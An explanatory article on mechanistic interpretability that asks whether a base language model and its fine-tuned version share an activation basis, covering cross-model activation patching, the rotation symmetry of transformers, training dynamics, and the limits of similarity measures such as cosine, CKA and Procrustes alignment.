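# Do a base model and its fine-tuned version share an activation basis?

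## What does patching between a base model and its fine-tune assume?

Developers create a base model by training a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. They or others can then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a narrower set of examples, such as conversations or arithmetic problems. Each set of weights saved during training is called a checkpoint. A base checkpoint and a checkpoint fine-tuned from it normally share an architecture, including the number of layers and the vector sizes, and differ only in the values of their weights.

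To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers often take activations (the intermediate vectors a network computes) from one checkpoint and insert them into the other. If the base model then behaves like the fine-tuned one, they conclude that the inserted activations carried the change. This conclusion assumes that a direction in activation space means the same thing in both checkpoints.

### The residual stream and activation patching

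Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of some thousands of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose parallel units (heads) move information from one token to another, and an MLP part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both compute something from it and add the result back. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the update at layer l as

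Z′ = Z(l−1) + Attn(Norm(Z(l−1)))

Z(l) = Z′ + MLP(Norm(Z′))

where Norm rescales the vector before each part reads it. The running sum Z is the residual stream. Since every layer reads from this sum and adds to it, the layers have to agree on what its directions mean. If an early layer marks a plural subject by pushing the vector along some direction, the later layer that picks the verb has to respond to that same direction. This assignment of meaning to directions is the model's activation basis. Training adjusts all the layers of one model together, so they come to agree. The architecture alone does not force two separately trained models into the same agreement.

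Activation patching is the standard way to test which parts of a model matter for a given output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of a single model. In the first run, the model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations. In the second, it processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run. If "Paris" appears in the third run but not in the second, that component carries something important for the answer. A common measure of the effect is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for "Paris" and "Rome". Zhang and Nanda scale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully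 restored the clean result.

Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. Swapping in another landmark gives the model an ordinary sentence. Adding random noise to the token vectors, the other common method, appears to put the model in states it never reaches on real text. The two methods also give different results for which components matter. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the swap.

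### Patching across checkpoints

Cross-checkpoint patching keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. Take two checkpoints A and B, an input x, and a component c that exists in both, for instance head 5 of layer 24. Run A on x and store the activation of c. Then run B on the same x, overwrite B's activation of c with the stored one, and let B's own weights compute everything downstream. In the notation of Sun and colleagues the patched run is

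B(x | do(z_c ← z_c(x | A)))

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. They score the patch by the share of the gap between the models that it closes: the score of patched B minus the score of plain B, divided by the score of A minus the score of plain B.

The component can be the output of a few heads, a few directions within a vector, or everything that attention stores about the prompt. If experimenters copy the full residual stream at every token, B's later layers run entirely on A's state, which is called stitching.

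Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the method, which they called cross-model activation patching, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They used an entity-tracking task in which the model reads a list of seven boxes and their contents, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and has to complete "Box F contains the". Chance accuracy is 0.14. The base model, Llama-7B, scored 0.66. Two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both scored 0.82, though neither had been trained on the box task. Goat-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. FLoat-7B was fine-tuned on the same data without LoRA.

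Prakash and colleagues first located the 72 heads that do the task in Llama-7B, which fall into four groups. Roughly, some heads work out the position of the right box in the list, Position Transmitter heads carry that position to the last token, and Value Fetcher heads use it to look up the object and write it into the output. With all other heads disabled, the same 72 scored 0.73 in Goat-7B and 0.72 in FLoat-7B, so most of the mechanism had survived fine-tuning. They then found larger circuits of 175 heads in each fine-tuned model, which contained much of the original one.

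The researchers used patching to test which step fine-tuning had improved. On identical prompts, they copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B into Llama-7B. Copying the Value Fetcher outputs raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models, while copying the Position Transmitter outputs gave a smaller but substantial gain. They inferred that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism already present in the base model by improving its position information and its representation of the object. They also noted that this success presupposed that the models encode information in compatible ways, since the fine-tuned models "could have been using completely different subspaces and/or norms to encode information".

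The Position Transmitter gain is stronger evidence on that last point than the Value Fetcher gain. Value Fetcher heads act directly on the output, so copying them mainly tests whether Llama-7B's final read-out can decode an object as Goat-7B represents it. When the Position Transmitter heads are copied, Llama-7B's own Value Fetcher heads have to use Goat-7B's position signal to attend to the right word. Both results concern one task and one direction of copying. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) later applied the method to two models trained further from the same base, one on consistent biographies and one on contradictory ones, so neither the source nor the receiver was the original checkpoint.

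### Three meanings of "compatible"

When a patch like this works, it is natural to say that the two models are compatible. The word can stand for any of these claims:

1. Same information: whatever one residual stream contains about the input, the other contains too.
2. Same directions: the two streams hold that information along the same directions.
3. Normal use: the receiving layers respond to the inserted activation as they respond to their own.

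Two models can encode the same information in different directions. Suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates, which record whether the subject is plural (+1) or singular (−1) and whether the tense is past (+1) or present (−1). Model A puts number first and tense second. Model B puts tense first and number second, and its later layers use that order. For a plural subject in the present tense, A computes (+1, −1) and B computes (−1, +1). A classifier trained on either model's activations recovers both facts perfectly. But if A's vector is patched into B, B's later layers treat the first coordinate as tense and the second as number, and produce a verb for a singular subject in the past tense.

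The same thing can happen in any number of dimensions. Suppose B's activations are a rotated or reflected copy of A's, h_B = R h_A, and B's next weight matrix undoes the change, W_B = W_A Rᵀ. Then W_B h_B = W_A RᵀR h_A = W_A h_A, because RᵀR is the identity for any rotation or reflection. Leaving normalisation aside, the two models give identical outputs on every input. But patching h_A into B gives W_A Rᵀ h_A, which generally differs from W_A h_A. A patch can therefore fail even when the two models behave identically and their activations carry the same information.

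Research on backtracking provides a real case for examining whether models that share directions also use them normally. A reasoning model backtracks when it stops partway through a solution ("Wait") and tries another route. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they took the average layer 10 activation about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking step and subtracted the average over the texts generally to get a direction. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions score near 0.

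Ward and colleagues then added these vectors to the residual stream while the models generated text. The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own direction did, but neither vector had that effect in the base model. Mismatched coordinates cannot explain this failure, because even the direction derived from the base model's own activations did not work there. The more likely explanation, which they favour, is that the base model already represented something along this direction and fine-tuning attached a new behaviour to it. They added a vector rather than replacing an activation, as patching does, and they examined only one pair of models, so the result shows that the gap can occur but not how common it is.

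### How a patch can mislead

Prakash and colleagues got a positive result. If Llama-7B had stayed at 0.66, that would not have shown that it lacked the machinery to use what Goat-7B computes. In the toy models, B has all the machinery it needs and fails only because A's vector is in the wrong coordinates.

A patch can also fail because the experimenter copied the wrong part of the activation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports such a case. Copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in one preselected subspace, a "Fourier plane", into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying along the few directions in which the two models' activations differed most raised it from 36.3% to 73.0%, and 16 such directions at layer 18 recovered roughly 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The base model's later layers could therefore already use the information,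 although the first patch alone would have suggested otherwise.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, found that the late layers of instruction-tuned models do more to favour those models' preferred tokens when the early layers come from the same model than when they come from the base. A rotated basis would produce this pattern. To test that explanation, Zhou fitted the best single rotation or reflection between the two models' residual streams on half of the prompts and repeated the measurement on the rest. The dependence barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. One global rotation is therefore an unlikely cause, but changes confined to particular features could still contribute.

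Patching in the opposite direction is another useful check. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained LoRA fine-tunes of three models for 12 behaviours, then exchanged the KV cache (the stored keys and values that attention uses to access earlier tokens) between the base and fine-tuned models. Their "base" models had already had instruction tuning. Copying the fine-tune's cache into the base carried over most conventions, such as always answering in German, but capabilities such as extracting records as JSON mostly did not transfer. Loos and Eberle argue that the cache does not contain these capabilities because the fine-tuned weights produce them while the model generates the answer. The transfer would also have failed if the base model could not read the fine-tune's cache. But when they gave the fine-tuned models the base model's cache for the prompt, the capabilities suffered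 much less than the conventions did. The fine-tuned layers could evidently use the base model's activations, so a wholesale mismatch is unlikely, at least in that direction.

A successful patch can mislead too, because the inserted activation may put the receiver into a state it never enters by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a small geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r, with the points (r, 0) and (0, r) on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Sometimes this is harmless, because the direction of the excess doesn't affect the later layers. In what Grant and colleagues call pernicious cases, the unnatural state activates a pathway that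 is inactive on ordinary inputs, and that pathway may happen to produce the answer the experimenter hoped for.

Such successes are difficult to spot. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models hidden pathways designed to stay inactive on every test prompt, then checked which successful interventions depended on those pathways. A patched vector's distance from the model's natural activations can be a misleading warning sign. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than chance at finding the false successes, which tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

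It is less clear how often this happens when it has not been planted. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on abnormal downstream activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one grammatical task, but Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the directions known to carry the real signal from their search. That is close to a worst case, and an ordinary patch involves no such search.

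All of these tests used one model at a time. In that setting, a patch that copies a complete activation from another prompt inserts a vector that the model does produce on some input. Patching between checkpoints doesn't guarantee this. A fine-tuned model may push activations further along a familiar direction than the base model ever does, or combine features that the base model keeps apart, and the base model's later layers have had no training on the result. The damage is occasionally obvious from the output, but not when a patch raises accuracy. When Loos and Eberle replaced the whole cache of their semantic-parsing fine-tunes with the base model's, including the entries for generated tokens, 17 to 41% of the completions collapsed into repetition loops.

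For Llama-7B this risk is probably small, because a stray pathway would be unlikely to select the right object out of seven so often unless the patch had supplied the object's identity or position. The copied signals may also have been stronger than any Llama-7B produces itself, which is harder to rule out. That would still suggest that the models share directions, but it would leave open whether the receiving layers were working normally.

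## Why would fine-tuning leave the activation basis in place?

As with the toy models, anyone can make a copy of a whole trained transformer that uses rotated coordinates but behaves identically. There is therefore no particular reason to expect two models trained from different random starting weights to end up with the same basis. But the way fine-tuning changes the weights does give reasons to expect a fine-tuned model and its base to share one.

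### The rotation symmetry

Let x be the residual-stream vector of one token, with d coordinates, and let R be any d × d rotation or reflection, so that RᵀR = I. Each weight matrix that touches the stream either writes to it or reads from it. The writing matrices W are the token embeddings and the output matrices of attention and the MLP. The reading matrices V are the query, key and value matrices, the MLP's input matrix, and the final output matrix that turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. Replace every W by RW and every V by VRᵀ, then follow a token through the network:

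1. The token's embedding was x and is now Rx.
2. RMSNorm, the normalisation in many current language models, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R · RMSNorm(x).
3. A reading matrix used to receive some normalised vector n and now receives Rn. It computes VRᵀRn = Vn, the same result as before, so the attention patterns and the MLP's neurons keep their values.
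4. The layer therefore has the same result a to write, and its writing matrix adds RWa to the stream. The new stream is Rx + RWa = R(x + Wa), a rotated copy of the old one.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat at every layer. At the end, the output matrix undoes the rotation as in step 3, and the scores are identical.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this result and used it to compress models. The method rotates the residual stream so that some coordinates carry very little of the signal, then deletes those coordinates.

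The proof needs a normalisation that treats all directions alike. In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which breaks step 2. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at 4-bit precision, avoids this by first multiplying the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices. LayerNorm, an older normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Rotations that leave this direction unchanged still work once the gains and offsets are removed from the normalisation. To allow other rotations, Ashkboos and colleagues move the mean subtraction into the preceding writing matrices, which turns the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

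Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to a model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm. On average, rounding errors raised the test loss (the average error in predicting the next token). The increase was tiny compared with the model's loss of about 3.02, and smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

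However, trained models show some preference for the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, whereas in a randomly oriented basis a strong feature should spread over many coordinates. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence that rounding errors weren't the cause either. Their tentative explanation is Adam, the algorithm most developers use to update weights, because it rescales the update to each weight separately, which gives the axes a special role.

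This preference would not give two independently trained models a shared basis. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) notes that Adam behaves identically if one reorders the axes or flips their signs. Two runs could therefore both align a strong feature with an axis, but with different axes depending on their random starting weights.

### What ties a fine-tuned model to its base

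Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models share exactly the same basis before the first update. Training would have to change all the matrices together to rotate that basis. If one layer started producing output in rotated coordinates while the others still used the old ones, later layers would process that output incorrectly and the loss would rise.

A coordinated rotation would leave the loss unchanged, but gradient descent doesn't push towards one. Gradient descent is the simplest training method: it computes the gradient ∇L, which is the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight, and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, transpose the reading matrices and place all the matrices side by side in one large matrix S with d rows. Rotating the whole model then simply replaces S by RS, and the symmetry becomes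 L(RS) = L(S). A gradual rotation has the form R = exp(tA), where A is an antisymmetric matrix (Aᵀ = −A) that fixes the planes of rotation and t sets how far it has turned. Because the loss is constant in t,

0 = d/dt L(exp(tA) S) at t = 0

0 = ⟨∇L(S), AS⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. AS is the direction in which the weights start to move when the model rotates. The gradient is perpendicular to it for every A, so a gradient-descent step has no component along any global rotation.

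Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived the general rule for any smooth change of the weights that leaves the loss alone. The symmetry comes from the architecture, so the rule holds for every dataset and every batch of examples. Switching from web text to chat transcripts therefore creates no push towards a rotation, and neither does the noise from training on small batches. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, doesn't create one either, since ⟨S, AS⟩ = 0 for any antisymmetric A. (If the gains stay separate, the weights follow a slightly different path under rotation. The derivation for the gradient still works along that path, although the result for weight decay is then only approximate.)

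The embeddings and the output matrix provide a second constraint. Ashkboos and colleagues note that a rotation has to extend back to the embeddings and forward to the output matrix, because every layer adds to the same stream. If fine-tuning leaves the embedding matrix E unchanged, a global rotation R must satisfy RE = E, which means it leaves every token vector where it was. A vocabulary usually contains many more tokens than the stream has coordinates, so the token vectors normally span the whole space. In that case R must be the identity, and fine-tuning cannot have rotated the basis globally.

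How much fine-tuning changes the token embeddings depends on the training run. If a model has separate input and output matrices, a training example produces no gradient for the input embeddings of tokens it doesn't contain. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset therefore changes many of these embeddings only through weight decay, if at all. If the model uses one matrix for both purposes, every token's vector changes a little at each step. It is reasonable to expect small changes to the embeddings, but this isn't guaranteed, because full fine-tuning can move all of them.

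LoRA adds a tighter restriction. Rotating a writing matrix W by R means adding (R − I)W to it, and a LoRA adapter can add only a low-rank matrix. If W has full rank and the adapter has rank 16, R can turn at most 16 dimensions, so at least 4,080 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional stream must stay fixed. If the developer applies adapters only to the attention and MLP matrices, even this partial rotation would conflict with the unchanged embeddings, which still write in the original basis. LoRA doesn't, however, limit how far each matrix can change in the directions its adapter affects.

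### Where the gradient argument weakens

The gradient condition applies at each moment of training, but it doesn't guarantee that the total rotation is zero after a long run. For some other symmetries, the condition at each moment does keep a quantity constant throughout training. For example, if rescaling a group of weights has no effect on the loss, infinitely small gradient steps keep the total size of those weights constant. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) showed in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* that the corresponding quantity for rotations is always zero, so it carries no information. The gradient condition only requires the angular momenta of the columns of S to cancel in every plane at each moment. This still allows a net rotation, just as a falling cat with no overall spin can turn over by changing its shape.

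A small example shows how this could happen to weights. Treat two columns of S as arrows of length 1 in a plane.

1. Turn the first arrow by +10° and the second by −10°. Their angular momenta cancel.
2. Double the length of the second arrow.
3. Restore the original angle between them. Angular momentum grows with the square of length, so the second arrow now counts four times as much. For the momenta to cancel, the first has to turn by −16° and the second by only +4°.
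4. Shrink the second arrow back to length 1.

Both arrows have their original lengths and the same angle between them, but the pair has rotated by −6°. Gradient descent on a single fixed loss couldn't complete this exact loop, because the loss would have to keep falling and still end where it began. Changing batches remove that obstacle, and a path that doesn't return to its starting point can include a similar rotation. The effect shrinks quickly when the weights change little. If the second arrow stretches by 1% instead of doubling, the net rotation is about 0.1°. Accumulated rotation is therefore a more serious possibility for long or aggressive fine-tuning than for a brief run.

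Real training also takes steps of finite size, and Kunin and colleagues showed that this breaks the conservation laws. In an image classifier trained without weight decay, rescaling symmetry should have kept certain weight norms constant, but they grew steadily because each step perpendicular to the weights also slightly increases their norm. Kunin and colleagues did not work out the case of rotations.

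Adam is a bigger departure from the theory because its update doesn't follow the gradient. Suppose a model has two weights, currently (2, 1), and its loss depends only on their distance from the origin, falling as that distance shrinks. Gradient descent moves the point straight towards the origin, so its angle stays at about 27°. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount. With a step of 0.5, the point lands at (1.5, 0.5), and its angle drops by about 8° to about 18°, even though the loss is rotationally symmetric.

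*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* measures how much the choice of coordinates affects training on a matrix-fitting problem. The experiment starts the same training run in two coordinate systems, one rotated relative to the other, then rotates the second run's parameters back for comparison. Under gradient descent, the two runs agreed to within rounding error. Under Adam, their parameters differed by up to 91% of their size during the first 40 steps, and the fitted matrices differed by about a third of their size.

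The dependence on axes also appears in language models. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well when the parameter space is randomly rotated before training, and *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports the same for a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model. These experiments show that the gradient argument doesn't carry over to Adam, but the models were trained from scratch, so the results don't measure whether Adam rotates a model during fine-tuning. Adam might even help keep the basis in place. If it aligned the base model's strongest features with certain axes, fine-tuning with Adam uses those same axes, and there is no obvious reason for the features to move off them.

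### Evidence from loss basins

Averaging the weights of two models can reveal a large rotation between their activation bases. If a copy of a model differs from it only by a rotation R of angle φ in one plane, the two work equally well. Averaging their weights gives writing matrices (I + R)W/2 and reading matrices V(I + Rᵀ)/2, where W and V are the original model's matrices. Leaving normalisation aside, a signal written and then read in that plane is multiplied by (1 + cos φ)/2. The signal vanishes at 180° and is halved at 90°, but more than 99% of it remains at 10°, so this check can easily miss a small rotation.

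Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs to classify other images, including drawings and chest X-rays. They then evaluated networks at points along the straight line between two sets of final weights. Performance stayed high all the way between two fine-tunes of the same pretrained network, so the two lay in one loss basin, a region of weights in which the loss stays low. It dropped sharply between two networks trained from random weights, even if both had started from the same random weights.

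If the same coordinates play the same roles in two fine-tunes, the simplest explanation is that both inherited those roles from their shared base model. The result doesn't transfer directly to language models because it comes from image networks, which apply some operations to each channel separately. They therefore lack the full rotation symmetry of a transformer, and mismatches between them usually involve reordered channels.

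*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) finds that, on tasks such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, fine-tunes of one pretrained language model can settle in a few separate loss basins rather than one. These basins go with different ways of generalising to unfamiliar data. The fine-tunes had apparently not relabelled their neurons, because a search for the best way to match up the neurons within each attention head left every neuron where it was. The search did not cover directions in the residual stream, but it does mean that a loss barrier between two models is, on its own, poor evidence of a changed basis.

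Sharing a basin doesn't keep the activations the same, either. Neyshabur and colleagues used CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation, to compare the chest X-ray model with the pretrained network it came from. The score fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last, about as low as the score between two networks trained from random weights. Rotating the basis would not lower the score, so the features themselves must have changed. Chest X-rays are very unlike ImageNet photographs, so this is probably a severe case.

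### Changes to individual features

Even where the gradient argument holds exactly, it rules out only global rotations, which are a small share of the possible changes. A stream of 4,096 coordinates can rotate in about 8.4 million independent directions, roughly 0.1% of the dimensions in which a model with 7 or 8 billion weights can move. A global rotation can never lower the loss, but moving a single feature can. For example, if two features interfere because their directions overlap, training may separate them.

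Suppose that the base model marks a plural subject along a direction u, which an early layer writes and a later layer reads. Fine-tuning could rotate the direction that both layers use by 30°, towards a perpendicular direction w. The fine-tuned model would still produce the right verb, because the two layers would still match. The embeddings would not have to change, so the anchor would not prevent the shift. But if someone patched the fine-tuned model's activation into the base model, the base model's later layer would receive only 87% of the plural signal (cos 30°). The patch would also add a component along w with half the signal's original strength, and the base model may use w to represent something unrelated.

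The results on language models so far fit this picture better than they fit a global rotation. Zhou's best single rotation between base and instruction-tuned models barely changed the mismatch he was trying to explain. Ward and colleagues' two backtracking directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, which puts them about 42° apart. Some of that angle may come from noise in estimating the directions, but some could also come from a change in how the reasoning model represents this one feature.

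## What do cosine similarity, CKA and Procrustes alignment measure?

Researchers usually measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model's activations by running the base and fine-tuned checkpoints on the same text and computing a similarity score. Each score is unaffected by certain kinds of change, and some of the most popular ones are unaffected by rotations, which would make a patch fail.

In the formulas below, x and y are the residual-stream vectors that the base and fine-tuned models compute for the same token at the same layer. The matrices X and Y contain these vectors for n tokens, with one row per token and one column for each of the d coordinates. ‖·‖ is the length of a vector or the Frobenius norm of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

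### Comparing one token at a time

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity between two vectors x and y ignores their lengths, so doubling y doesn't change it. The relative distance, ‖y − x‖ / ‖x‖, depends on both direction and length. It can be noticeable even when the cosine is high. For example, if x and y have equal length and a cosine of 0.99, the distance between them is still about 14% of that length.

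The length of a patched-in vector matters because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised residual stream. If the vector is twice as long as usual, the later layers' outputs are about half as large relative to it.

The raw cosine also includes whatever is common to all tokens. If every activation contains the same large vector, any two of them will have a high cosine. The centred cosine removes this common part by subtracting each model's average activation first:

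cos(x − x̄, y − ȳ)

As a result, it ignores any constant shift that fine-tuning adds to every token's activation. A patch would carry that shift into the base model, so the size of ȳ − x̄ is worth reporting separately.

### Comparing patterns across tokens

CKA compares the relationships among tokens. Its linear version, which most studies use, first subtracts the average from each column of X and Y. The matrix XXᵀ then holds the dot product of every pair of tokens in the base model, and YYᵀ holds the same for the fine-tuned model. CKA is the cosine between these two tables of numbers, treated as long vectors. An algebraic identity gives an equivalent form that is cheaper to compute when there are many tokens:

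CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

If R is a rotation or reflection, (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The rotation has therefore disappeared before the comparison between the models begins.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* to compare networks trained from different random weights, which can't be expected to share a basis. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, then searched for the best match in one network for each layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best method based on canonical correlation analysis, an older technique.

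Kornblith and colleagues also explained why a similarity measure shouldn't ignore every invertible linear transformation. When a representation has at least as many coordinates as there are examples, a measure that ignores them all generally gives the same score whatever the representation contains. CKA therefore ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but changes when some directions are stretched relative to others.

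Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings the rows of XR as close as possible to the rows of Y. After centring both matrices, the squared error is

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R. The singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ splits this matrix into two orthogonal matrices, U and V, and a diagonal matrix Σ of non-negative numbers σ₁, σ₂, and so on. No choice of R can make the trace larger than the sum of these numbers, and R = UVᵀ reaches that limit. The smallest possible error, called the residual, is therefore

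‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Researchers often scale X and Y to a norm of 1 first, so the residual ranges from 0 to 2 and doesn't depend on the overall size of X or Y.

Rotation doesn't change the residual or CKA, but Procrustes alignment also produces the rotation R. Comparing the residual with the error before alignment (with R set to the identity) shows how much of the difference a single rotation can explain. With both matrices scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, the error before alignment is 2 − 2 tr(XᵀY), and tr(XᵀY) is close to a weighted average of the tokens' centred cosines, with more weight on longer vectors.

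Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the ranking of distances. It lists each token's k closest other tokens in each model, then averages the fraction that appear in both lists over all tokens. A rotation, a constant shift or a uniform rescaling leaves these lists unchanged. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, gives the formula for a hybrid called CKNNA, which computes CKA using only pairs of tokens that are close neighbours in both models.

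### A rotation that CKA cannot detect

Suppose the base model produces these activations for four tokens:

(1, 0, 10), (0, 1, 10), (−1, 0, 10), (0, −1, 10)

In the fine-tuned model, the first two coordinates have turned by 90 degrees:

(0, 1, 10), (−1, 0, 10), (0, −1, 10), (1, 0, 10)

The measures give very different results:

- The raw cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, for every token, because the third coordinate dominates. The relative distance is 0.14.
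- Subtracting the average, (0, 0, 10), removes the third coordinate. The first token is now (1, 0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1, 0) in the fine-tuned one, so their centred cosine is 0. The same is true of the other three.
- For CKA, ‖YᵀX‖² = 8 and ‖XᵀX‖ = ‖YᵀY‖ = √8. The score is 8/8 = 1.
- With both matrices scaled to 1, the Procrustes error is 2 before alignment and 0 afterwards. R contains the 90-degree turn.
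- With k = 2, the nearest-neighbour overlap is 1.

Suppose a later layer of the base model reads the first coordinate. On these four tokens it normally receives 1, 0, −1, 0. Patching in the fine-tuned model's activations changes this to 0, −1, 0, 1. The correlation between the two sequences is zero, so the layer has lost the signal completely, even though the CKA score is perfect and the raw cosine is 0.99. CKA cannot test whether two models share a basis, because it gives the same score whether or not they do.

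The centred cosine detects the turn but not its cause. If the fine-tuned model's later layers also read the turned coordinates, the basis has rotated. If they still read the original ones, the directions have kept their meaning and the fine-tuned model is computing different values for these tokens. The activations are the same in both cases, so a researcher has to examine what the later layers do with them to tell which occurred. A high centred cosine is easier to interpret, because large changes of either kind would have lowered it.

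The table shows which changes each measure can detect. The Procrustes rows are for centred matrices scaled to the same size, and the nearest-neighbour row is for Euclidean distance.

| Measure | Rotation | Constant shift | Uniform rescaling | Change in one small feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | Yes, unless a large common part hides it | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Centred cosine | Yes | No | No | Hardly |
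| Relative distance | Yes, unless a large common part hides it | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Linear CKA | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Procrustes residual | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Procrustes rotation R, compared with the identity | Yes | No | No | Hardly |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | No | No | No | Sometimes |

### Massive activations

In the example, the third coordinate is ten times as large as the others. Language models can have coordinates that stand out much more, known as massive activations. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 on every token and the remaining coordinates together have a length of 50. Even if fine-tuning reversed the sign of every other coordinate, the raw cosine would be 0.995.

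Centring solves this if the large coordinate is constant, and the centred cosine is then −1. If the coordinate varies, centring only partly solves the problem. For example, if the coordinate goes up or down by 100 from token to token in the same way in both models, the centred cosine is 0.6, even though every other coordinate has reversed.

Massive activations can also occur on only a few tokens. Suppose the first token in every 50-token prompt has an activation 100 times as long as the rest, pointing the same way in both models. Subtracting the average then shifts every ordinary token by the same vector, which is twice as long as the token's own activation. Two models with unrelated ordinary activations would then have a centred cosine of about 0.8. Leaving such tokens out before computing the average avoids this.

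CKA is even more sensitive to extreme tokens, because it squares quantities that already grow with the square of the activation vector's length. Suppose 999 tokens have activation vectors of length 1 and one has a vector of length 100. If the two models agree on the long vector, CKA is about 0.99 or higher, even if they have nothing in common on the other 999.

CKA can also be low when almost all the activations are unchanged. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) derived a formula for the CKA between a set of activations and a copy with one point moved far away. For 10,000 points of similar length spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the score falls from 1 towards 0.001 as the point moves away. They saw the same collapse with an image classifier's activations on 10,000 training images, although they had to move the point a long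 way. So fine-tuning can lower CKA sharply just by creating or removing one massive activation.

Rank-based measures are much less vulnerable to extreme tokens. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score based on triplets of tokens. The score is the fraction of triplets for which the two models agree on whether the first token is closer to the second or the third, so unrelated activations get about 0.5. By the paper's bound, one extreme token among 1,000 can change the score by at most 0.003. The score also covers all neighbourhood sizes, whereas nearest-neighbour overlap depends on the chosen number of neighbours, k, and ignores their order. But it uses only distances between tokens, so it can't detect a rotation either.

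### Too few tokens

CKA also tends to be too high when there are few tokens relative to coordinates. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two matrices of unrelated random numbers. When both have d columns and n rows, it reduces to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

For a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, this gives about 0.80 with 1,000 tokens and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions than random numbers do, so the bias is smaller, but it can still be large enough to hide a real change.

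The cause is the diagonal of XXᵀ, which holds each token's dot product with itself. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries are small compared with the diagonal. The tables for any two models look alike because both have large diagonals.

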